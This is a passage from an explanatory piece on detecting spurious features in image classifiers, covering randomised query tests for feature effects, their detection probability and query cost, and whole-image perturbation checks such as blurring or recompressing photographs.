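Bilodeau and colleagues' solution is to define the question precisely and query the model. For example, a developer might ask whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature changes by up to δ. The test changes the feature at random n times and looks for a large enough change in the output. It never raises a false alarm if the feature has no effect. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, the test detects a real effect with a probability of

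1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

Adding or removing the whole watermark takes far fewer queries, because it reduces the ten pixels to one feature with two values. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding a tag and counting how often the label changed. This doesn't test every small change to the pixels, but the effect of the whole watermark is usually what we need to know.

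The theorem does not apply to direct testing, which uses the model's outputs instead of the attributions. Model B's attributions at snow shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would be −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so a developer who had them would clearly see the rise. But with one feature and a fixed baseline, using these attributions amounts to reading the model's outputs.

The developer still has to think of the feature before testing it. Trying every superpixel in a photograph with 40 of them means 40 tests, and trying every pair means 780 more, but none of these would test for compression or blur. Some whole-image tests are quick enough to run even when the developer suspects nothing. The developer can recompress, blur, tint, crop or pad every photograph in a sample and count how many labels change. A large count is a reason to investigate, even if the summary of explanations showed nothing unusual.
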